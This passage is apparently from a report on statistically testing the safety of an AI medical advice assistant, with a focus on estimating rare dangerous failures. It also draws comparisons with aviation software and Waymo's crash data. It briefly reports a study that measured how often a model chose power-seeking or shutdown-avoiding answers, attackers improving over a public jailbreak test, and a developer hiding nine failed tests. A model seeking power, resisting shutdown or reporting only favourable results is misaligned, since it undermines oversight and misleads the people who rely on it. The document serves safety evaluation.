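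Measuring the overlap also shows how much each layer adds. Yang added a package of rules that cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The extra rules can still add false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly stop 2% of routine messages will together stop between 2% and 4%.

A test needs a separate rule for counting referrals to a human. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't, and this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. At a hospital with nobody on duty to read the referrals, 9.8% is the right figure.

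### A plan written before the test

Many decisions could now bias the result, such as whether to count partial refusals, late replies or referrals as failures. Chen and colleagues recommend setting the protocol and the analysis in advance, and locking the product before anyone sees the test data. A short plan for the advice assistant might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of new emergency conversations in the phone app in which the first reply would leave an adult in danger |
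| Life-threatening emergencies | No failures in 299 cases (upper bound under 1%) |
| Less urgent conditions | At most one failure in 93 cases (upper bound under 5%) |
| Effect of the control | Lower end of the 95% interval for the paired reduction above 5 points |
| Usefulness | Upper end of the 95% interval for lost good answers below 2 points, in 2,000 routine questions |
| Exclusions | Only cases that two doctors call unanswerable before seeing any reply |
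| Errors | Timeouts, empty replies and unreadable grades count as failures |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after every planned run |

How errors are counted can decide the outcome. If 15 of 500 runs time out and 10 of the other 485 fail, dropping the timeouts gives a failure rate of 2.1%, while counting them as failures gives 5%. Chen and colleagues suggest calculating this worst case for any product that discards difficult inputs. In their example, two skin-checking apps use the same diagnostic program, but one looks more accurate because it rejects more photographs as blurred.

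Grading software needs a rule for errors as well. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how cheaper ways of running a model affect its safety, counted any grade its software couldn't read as safe. This rule wrongly counted one grade as safe, an "unsafe" with a stray letter in front, but it made no difference because that was the only unreadable grade among the main grader's 213,816.

A system that truly falls short on any one criterion has at most a small chance of meeting it, so requiring the assistant to meet all the criteria doesn't make it easier for a bad system to pass. But a good system is also less likely to pass. If a good assistant had an 80% chance of meeting each of four independent criteria, it would meet all four only 41% of the time. The team should allow for this when it chooses the number of cases.

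Researchers sometimes have to depart from their plans. Yang had to abandon an analysis rule fixed in advance because of the unexpected model version, and discloses this in the paper. The mechanical-limits study labels each comparison as planned or exploratory, so readers can give less weight to findings from comparisons the team thought of after seeing the data.

### Ten attempts at a 5% chance

A system with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing 299 cases without a failure. If the developer gives the same system ten tests, each with 299 fresh cases, the chance that it passes at least one is

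1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

The developer could then publish the clean test and leave out the other nine. The same thing can happen without dishonesty if a team adjusts its instructions after each failed test and none of the adjustments helps.

The simplest remedy is to publish every test. If the developer wants ten chances to pass, it can also divide the allowed 5% chance of a false pass among them (a Bonferroni correction). Each test then has a limit of 0.5%, which requires 528 clean cases instead of 299.

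A team may instead want to choose the best of many settings for one filter. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses a method called Learn-then-Test to choose among 101 thresholds. The method starts from the hypothesis that a setting is unsafe, meaning that its true failure rate is above the limit. It certifies the setting only if the test finds so few failures that the result would be unlikely under that hypothesis. Feng and colleagues frame certification with an imperfect grader in the same way, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

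A team can test many thresholds without a Bonferroni correction by fixing their order beforehand, from strictest to loosest, testing each at the 5% level, and stopping at the first that isn't certified. To certify any unsafe threshold, the team would have to wrongly certify the first unsafe one in the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The team can then pick the most useful of the certified thresholds.

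### Looking at the results early

Testing with doctors is expensive, so testers want to stop after 400 of 1,000 planned cases if the answer is already clear. Stopping early for success can produce a false pass, because a lucky run at any point would be enough to end the test, but stopping after too many failures can't. Ordinary confidence intervals are designed for a single analysis at a sample size fixed in advance.

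A team can plan from the start to test in two stages. Suppose it runs 368 cases and accepts the assistant if none fails. If exactly one fails, it runs 129 more and accepts the assistant if all of those pass. An assistant with a 1% failure rate has a 2.5% chance of being accepted at each stage, or 5% overall. One that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 92% chance of being accepted, about the same as in the earlier design with 473 cases and one failure allowed, but the test needs only about 400 cases on average. Drug trials can use interim results in a similar way, and the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* covers changes to a trial that its planners specified beforehand.

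Other methods allow a look after every case. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use one based on betting. For the advice assistant, a simple version starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1% or more. Each pass multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by ten. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

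0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

so the bet makes no profit on average, whenever the team stops. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The team can check after every case and accept the assistant as soon as the stake reaches 20.

That takes 332 cases if none fails, only 33 more than the fixed test, and each failure adds about 255. The number of extra cases depends heavily on the method, though. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose bound that also holds at every sample size. Even with no failures, that bound would need about 32,000 cases to show a rate under 1%, because it doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare. Efficient testing methods also don't always permit early stopping. *CELEUS* (2026) notes that methods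 which choose the most informative cases as they go typically give intervals that may not hold if the tester keeps checking them and stops at will.

### After the model changes

The 10-point reduction applies only to the version that the team tested, and it may not hold once the developer replaces the underlying model. The new model might produce fewer unsafe answers without the control, or it might not follow the instruction that the old one followed. The team has to repeat the tests with the control on and off, rerun the routine questions, and check again how the layers overlap. It also needs new test cases, since developers will have tuned the product on the old ones, and new attacks if anyone has a reason to defeat the control.

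Smaller changes call for a paired comparison of the old and new versions. Kübler and colleagues used McNemar's test, looking only for declines. Switching to different hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8% of individual results but caused no significant decline. Storing some of the model's working numbers less precisely lowered the score by 0.79 percentage points, which the test clearly detected. The score of one compressed version of a larger model fell from 57% to 18%, apparently because of a bug in the serving software.

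Counting changed results isn't enough to find a decline. Two compressed versions of the small model each changed about 9% of results, but only one became less accurate. *SafeStart* tests whether a new configuration changes more safety grades than simply rerunning the original does. This detects a change, and McNemar's test then shows whether the results got worse.

A decline may also affect only one hazard. If the update damages the assistant's handling of strokes but nothing else, a test that pools ten types of emergency may miss it. Kübler and colleagues therefore also test the largest drop among their benchmarks, using simulation to account for the largest of several drops looking big by chance.

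Their suggestion for saving money suits tests of accuracy better than tests of safety. They recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, and 5,604 of their 12,032 questions gave the same result in all ten runs. Removing those questions would have cut the cost of the test by about half, but the test would have missed 14% of the changes that one form of compression caused. For the advice assistant, the missed changes could be emergencies that it had always handled correctly and now gets wrong. The team should therefore keep its stable cases, at least for hazards that can kill.

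Models are sometimes updated without notice. Richter and colleagues designed their betting test partly for regulators who can use a model only through its public interface and want to check that it still behaves like the certified version. They removed the safety training from three models in steps. For one model, the test detected even the smallest change in almost 80% of trials, using up to 2,000 samples, and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. A tolerance setting lets the tester ignore shifts too small to matter. However, the test measures changes in the overall distribution of scores, so it would be less effective at detecting a rise in rare failures. If the assistant's failure rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, 500 emergency cases would contain only two more failures on average.

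Small losses that are each acceptable can also add up to an unacceptable one. With a non-inferiority margin of 2 points, five updates could each pass a comparison with the previous version and together lose up to 10 points. The team should therefore keep the version it originally accepted, or at least its recorded replies, and compare every update with the original as well as with the previous version.

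## How can failures too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

Suppose the advice assistant passes 1,000 different emergency cases without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous replies in a million emergencies. A clean result also doesn't distinguish a good assistant from a far better one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts systems that work 99.9% of the time with systems that work 99.999% of the time. In a million emergencies, an assistant of the first kind would fail about 1,000 times and one of the second kind about 10 times, yet the weaker assistant would have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 test cases.

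Enough test runs would measure a rare failure rate directly, but running and grading them is expensive. If a test finds x failures, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1/√x of the rate itself, so reducing it to about 30% of the rate takes ten failures. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, finding ten takes about a million runs. Popular services pass that volume quickly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

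A failure can be rare because few messages trigger it, as in system B, or because each message triggers it on few runs, as in system A. Some methods forecast the failures that would appear in a much larger set of messages. Others deliberately make the failure more common, then adjust the estimate to correct for the increase.

### Forecasting from the ten worst cases

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method for forecasting failures from a test in which nothing failed. It starts from each test case's probability of failure, which they call the elicitation probability. Two messages can both pass even if one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the other a 1 in a billion chance, and the forecast uses that difference.

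The tester first measures this probability, p, for each message in the test. If the failure is one particular sentence, this takes no repeated runs, because multiplying the model's probabilities for each token of the sentence gives p directly. The tester then converts p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. With natural logarithms, it is −2.63 for a probability of 1 in a million, −2.22 for 1 in 10,000 and 0.37 for 50%.

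Next, the tester takes the ten highest scores and notes what share of the test messages, S, scored at least that high. In a test of 1,000 messages, S is 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth highest. A straight line through the ten points gives

log S = aψ + b

In a larger set of n messages, the highest score should be near the point where S is 1/n. Solving for that score and converting it back to a probability gives

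ψ = −(log n + b)/a and p = exp(−exp(−ψ))

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 messages, the tenth-worst has a 1 in a million chance of a dangerous reply and the worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Drawing the line through just these two points, for simplicity, gives this forecast:

| Messages | Failure probability of the worst one | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) | 10^−6 |
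| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 10^−2.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 10^−1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 10^−1.2 |

Each tenfold increase in messages cuts the exponent by a third. Running each of the 1,000 test messages once would almost certainly produce no failures and so would not reveal this growth.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume this type, partly by analogy with how regularly language models' errors shrink as training grows. This gives a reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it continues. The Beta model for repeated attacks makes a similar assumption,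 but it extrapolates to more attempts at the same requests, whereas this method extrapolates to more requests.

### The worst message and the whole million

The table shows what Jones and colleagues call worst-query risk, the highest failure probability of any one message. They separate it from aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n messages gets a dangerous reply when each runs once:

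1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 messages each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the worst-query risk (the highest chance for any single message) is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk (the chance that at least one fails) is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single message was likely to fail. To forecast the aggregate risk, they simulate a large set of messages, drawing most of the failure probabilities from the test and the highest ones from the fitted line.

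Worst-query risk matters most when people can copy a message that works. Aggregate risk is suitable when a single failure would be a catastrophe. For the advice assistant, aggregate risk quickly becomes uninformative as cases add up. Over a million emergencies, it would be close to 100% whether the assistant failed once in 1,000 cases or once in 100,000. The expected number of failures, which is the sum of the per-case probabilities, would still differ, with 1,000 failures at the higher rate and 10 at the lower.

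### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results are evidence about the method, not about current models. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most of the tests, a failure meant that the tested model produced one specific harmful sentence.

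Forecasts of the worst result in 90,000 requests, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This fell to 72% across a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 requests. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the top ten.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as a success if the truth were 1 in 100. The average error was much larger than these percentages suggest, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50 (about 250 for the baseline). Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have missed by a factor of a thousand or more.

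Defining failure as producing a specific sentence is also odd, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 replies to each request and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability of such a reply would exceed 50%. But running 1,000 requests 100 times each produces 100,000 outputs, which cancels much of the saving.

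The test closest to ordinary use involved no attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) for various roles, some medical, and answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open conversation.

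### Making the failure common on purpose

Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous reply to a particular message about a stroke only if it makes three unlikely choices in a row. It calls the symptoms mild 1 time in 50. When it does, it recommends rest 1 time in 50. When it does both, it leaves out the advice to call an ambulance 1 time in 40. The chance of all three is 1 in 100,000.

In importance sampling, the tester alters the model so that the failure happens often, then gives each failure less weight to make up for it. If the altered model makes each bad choice half the time, one reply in eight is dangerous, and 1,000 runs give about 125 failures. The weight of each is its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one:

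(1/50 × 1/50 × 1/40) / (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 0.00008

The estimated failure rate is 125 × 0.00008 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. At that rate, finding 125 failures with the real model would take about 12.5 million runs.

Multilevel splitting leaves the model as it is and spends more effort on the replies that are going wrong. The tester starts 1,000 replies, and about 20 call the symptoms mild. The tester discards the rest, copies those 20 until there are 1,000 again, and lets each copy continue. About 20 recommend rest. After another round of copying, about 25 leave out the ambulance. The estimate is the product of the three shares:

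20/1,000 × 20/1,000 × 25/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

If the copies behave independently, 3,000 partial replies give a standard error of about 37% of the failure rate. 3,000 ordinary runs have a 97% chance of producing no failures.

Real replies rarely divide into three clear steps, so splitting needs a score that identifies partial replies likely to end in failure. A good score is hard to learn because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, an event with probability μ appears on average only once in 1/μ ordinary runs. The paper therefore separates the signal that guides the search from the definition of failure, so a rough signal may waste runs but doesn't change what counts as a failure.

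Importance sampling has a more serious weakness, because it can only reweight failures that the altered model produces. Suppose the real assistant also recommends a harmful dose of aspirin in 2 of every 100,000 replies, but the altered one does so only once in a million. The true failure rate is 3 in 100,000. In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 altered runs, no harmful aspirin reply turns up, and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000. In the remaining tests, a single such reply has a weight of 20 and raises the estimate to 2%. The estimates are right on average over many tests, but a team that runs only one test will almost always get about a third of the true rate.

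### From single tokens to whole replies

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) extended work on this problem from image classifiers to language models. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a small model choose a particular token. The model always chose its most likely token, so only the input was random. They picked tokens with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls.

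Importance sampling, with inputs altered to favour the chosen token, was the most accurate method. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating into its tail. This was less accurate but still better than plain sampling, and it doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure. The models had only one to four layers, the inputs were artificial, such as strings of random English words, and a dangerous medical reply is much harder to define than the appearance of a chosen token.

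Later methods estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model by steering its activations, then reweights their replies. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry for the same purpose.

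Liu and colleagues use a method related to multilevel splitting that keeps some of the replies that seem unlikely to fail. Suppose 100 half-written replies each have a weight of 0.01 and two look alarming. The tester copies those two until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and cuts the other 98 to 50, each with a weight of 0.98/50. If five of the alarming replies end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Because each group keeps its total weight, poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but still right on average.

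The sampling method was tested on TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, which was given a story to continue. About a million direct runs put the rate of toxic endings at 1.24 in 100,000. The best versions of the method averaged between 1.25 and 1.29 in 100,000 across 40 trials of 14,336 samples each. But the spread between trials was about 2 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself, so a single trial could be badly wrong. These versions grouped the replies by the model's activations at first and by the grader's score later, and were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the grader's score throughout was less than half as efficient as plain sampling.

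On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger open model, Liu and colleagues report average errors of 14% to 26% for three kinds of harmful request, compared with 31% to 129% for the steering method. They ran only five trials, and the true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for plain sampling to measure with a reasonable amount of computation.

The clearer advantage is that the same samples can be reused when the definition of failure changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues loosened the definition until more than six times as many stories counted as toxic. When activations had guided the early grouping, estimates from the stored samples stayed within about 2% of the reference, while the importance-sampling estimates were about 60% too low. If doctors decided after a test that "see a doctor today" was unsafe advice for a stroke, the team could regrade its stored replies.

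### Running the safety training in reverse

Fine-tuning a model to suppress a failure changes the probability of each token, and those changes show how to bring the failure back. In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri measured failures in blends of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and a less safe version of it, then extrapolated the trend to Qwen 3 4B itself (*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*).

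Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reduced the graded part of this procedure to a single batch. Suppose an insecure piece of code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the base model's next token and a 1 in 10,000 chance after fine-tuning. Reversing that change takes the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, and reversing it again takes it to about 1 in 11. In general, with amplification A, the new log-probability of each token is

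log p_base + A(log p_base − log p_fine-tuned) − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

The base model is at A = 0 and the fine-tuned one at A = −1.

The next step is to choose how far to amplify. Failures are still rare if amplification is too weak, but if it is too strong, nearly every output fails and the trend flattens. ALE finds a suitable level without grading, by measuring how far the amplified model's token probabilities have moved from the base model's. In the main example, the model had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through its timing. The chosen level was 4.5, at which 124 of 1,024 outputs failed.

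To get back to the real models, ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line with A. The slope comes from the failed outputs themselves, by calculating how quickly the probability of each one changes with A. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated rate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away, would be

(124/1,024) × e^(−5.5 × 1.6) = about 2 in 100,000

A slope 10% too small would make that estimate 2.4 times too high, so distance is costly.

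Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates of models based on Qwen3-8B, some as low as a few in 100,000. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. Each graded batch had 1,024 outputs, while measuring the rarest failures directly can take hundreds of thousands.

The same batches also show the aspirin problem. For one programming task, none of the fine-tuned model's insecure programs appeared among the amplified failures, and reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low. For another, reweighting was 11 times too high. The straight line was within about 30% for both tasks, but it missed badly elsewhere, with one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. Reweighting was more accurate than the line when the amplified failures covered nearly all the real ones, but only a large direct test can measure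 that coverage. A team can calculate both estimates from the same outputs and treat a large gap as a warning, although agreement wouldn't prove that either is right.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny rate

Choosing among these methods requires a way to score their errors. Squared error is useless here. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 for a true rate of 1 in a billion is 10,000 times too high, but its squared error is only about 10^−10. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio r of the true rate to the estimate:

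r − ln r − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so it penalizes underestimates more. It is also proper, meaning that the best strategy is to report one's honest estimate. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, as estimates for rare events often are. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates using the known true rates, which nobody would have in practice.

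Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of proper losses that stay finite. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the loss is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−c) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and c sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. The two penalties are about equal at c = 1.5. With c = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's loss.

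Which method performed best depended on c. At c = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's version of multilevel splitting, which works on a model's activations, had the lowest loss for two of three small models and tied for the lowest on the third. At c = 2, Wu and Hilton's activation method did better because it tends to overestimate. A team making a safety claim would usually rather overestimate than underestimate, and it should decide how strong that preference is before it sees which estimator gives the lower number.

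### What survives when an assumption fails

All of these estimates rely on assumptions to go beyond the raw results. Jones and colleagues assume that the test messages come from the same distribution as the real ones. If the distributions differ, the forecast still applies to a larger batch of messages like those in the test, which in the misuse experiments were requests written by one model. Sometimes a team can correct for the difference. Suppose all the riskiest messages are in Portuguese, and Portuguese is ten times as common in real use as in the test. Then 100,000 real messages are about as risky as a million test messages, and the worst-query risk in the earlier table would be 6.5%, not 1.7%. Methods that estimate a rate for one prompt avoid this assumption, but even precise rates for 50 prompts would still come from a sample of only 50.

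It is harder to account for a kind of message that the test never included. Suppose 1 emergency message in 20,000 uses a regional phrase for stroke symptoms that the assistant always misreads. A test of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of containing none of them. The fitted line would then forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 messages, even though about five of them would fail every time. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses this weakness in the method of Jones and colleagues and finds that the forecasts usually overestimate risk, but can underestimate it when the test set misses a rare group with a high failure rate. The ordinary upper bound of 0.3% still holds because it doesn't depend on the shape of the tail, so a team should report it beside any forecast. The forecast also becomes less reliable as it extends to more messages. Jones and colleagues checked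 it over at most a thousandfold increase, much less than the increase from a thousand test cases to billions of conversations.

A hospital that buys the assistant probably can't see its token probabilities or those of the model before fine-tuning, so it can't use ALE or importance sampling of the model's replies. It could still run each message many times and fit Jones and colleagues' line, if at least ten messages fail at least once. Liu and colleagues' method can work with the grader's score alone, but the tester must be able to resume half-written replies, and that version did worse than plain sampling in the story test. Otherwise, the hospital can use its direct count and the upper bound, or ask the developer to run the other methods under an outsider's supervision.

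Grading errors distort these estimates more than they distort the results of an ordinary test. Suppose 1,000 messages never get a dangerous reply, and the team runs each 100 times with a grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. The ten worst messages would typically have four to six flags each, and extending the line would give a failure probability of around 10% for the worst of 100,000. In importance sampling, a single false alarm can badly inflate the estimate. In the stroke example, a reply in which the altered model made all three choices correctly has a weight of about 7.5. If the grader wrongly flagged one such reply in 1,000 runs, the estimate would jump from 0.001% to about 0.75%. Reichherzer and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using failures that a program could check. For medical replies, doctors should read every flagged output that contributes to the estimate,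 although that won't reveal the failures that the grader missed.

The forecasts also assume that users don't learn from the replies they get. This assumption matters more for the opioid control than for the emergency control. In Anthropic's week-long public test, the only full successes came in the last two days. A forecast based on the earlier messages would have applied to more messages like those, not to the ones that worked. Because learning will usually help attackers, a low forecast doesn't show that a control under attack is safe, though a high forecast is still a good reason to repair it.

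## Can testing alone show that serious failures are rare enough?

Rare-event estimators extrapolate from test data using assumptions about failures that nobody has seen. A team that doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can only run more cases and count the failures. Engineers who build aircraft software worked out decades ago how low a failure rate they can establish this way, and most of their reasoning applies to generative AI.

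### Three billion hours without a failure

A well-known requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this reasonable, even though the number looks extreme. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

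Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours on average takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, by the rule of three. That is about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that just met this requirement would run for over a million years on average before failing.

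The obstacle is smaller for systems that people use less often. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, and each one could cause a failure. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet the same requirement after about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. The advice assistant is closer to the second system, because the claim concerns failures per emergency and a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once. But someone also has to judge each answer, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than producing it. Doctors who spent a minute on each reply would take 50,000 hours to read the three million needed to support a claim of one failure in a million.

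Repairing faults as they appear improves a system less and less over time. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a military-style command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If developers retrain the assistant after a failure, its earlier clean cases are no longer direct evidence about the new version.

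### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a long clean record implies about the future. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, so that the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). They start with a prior that treats every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that density gives

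∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million.

The same reasoning applies to test cases. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, if n cases have passed without a failure, the chance that the next m all pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). An assistant that has passed 1,000 emergency test cases therefore has about an even chance of giving at least one dangerous reply in the next 1,000.

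Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore calculate how confident an observer would have to be before the test to reach the required confidence after it. Suppose the system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it completes a 1,000-hour test without one. In one of their examples, the observer must start at 45.8% to reach 50%. With the other priors they try, the starting figure is even closer to 50%. The test adds about four percentage points in that example, so nearly all of the observer's confidence comes from what they believed beforehand.

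### 275 million miles

Driving provides a more familiar example, with a known human failure rate to beat. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as people. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If no one dies during the test, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

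ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If some deaths occur, as Kalra and Paddock expect, the required distance is much longer.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
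| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of showing it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Testing the last claim about deaths would take the same fleet about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety through test driving alone. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so claims about them are much easier to test.

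### What 220 million driverless miles have shown

Ten years later, the self-driving car company Waymo has driven almost as far as the shortest of those distances for deaths. It reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. Its cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, about 3 instead of 50. They were also in 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

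The record supports a strong claim about serious injuries, but not yet one about deaths. Waymo considers the distance too short for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have caused two or three deaths over 220.6 million miles. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 9% chance of causing none, so even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car, the record would not have been conclusive. The fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, but only if the crashes that still happen aren't unusually deadly.

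*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a smaller improvement in a different measure. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police. Injury crashes were down by 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

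These results apply to the roads that Waymo uses. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo's comparison excludes motorways. There is also little data at first for each new city. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance its cars covered. The cars had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none either.

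Waymo's figures also combine every version of its software since the service began. The company says that researchers routinely pool versions when they study other safety technology, and that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. The pooled figures show how the service has affected safety so far, but they are weaker evidence about the safety of a recent update, which may account for only a small share of the miles.

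Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic still holds, although they also showed that a large improvement takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. Waymo collected the later data on public roads, after deciding that its cars were safe enough to drive there. A developer therefore needs other grounds for the initial decision to release.

### Evidence from the design

In other fields, engineers can supplement test results by building in a margin. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will almost certainly hold the expected one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks a comparable measure of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. Adversarial testing doesn't provide such a margin for a language model, since a model that passes difficult adversarial cases can still fail on a plainly worded message.

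A good record with earlier products can also add confidence. If a company's method has produced n products that all met their target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the next product still has about a 1 in 7 chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. It would be even harder to argue that an assistant with a new underlying model resembles its predecessor.

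A mathematical proof doesn't require sampling, but it applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. No one has a formal description of every dangerous medical reply. Proof is more useful for a small part with a simple job, such as a program that displays the ambulance number whenever a separate filter raises an alarm. The filter would still need testing. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing systems with few interacting parts whose failures affect one another in simple ways.

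### Asking less of each barrier

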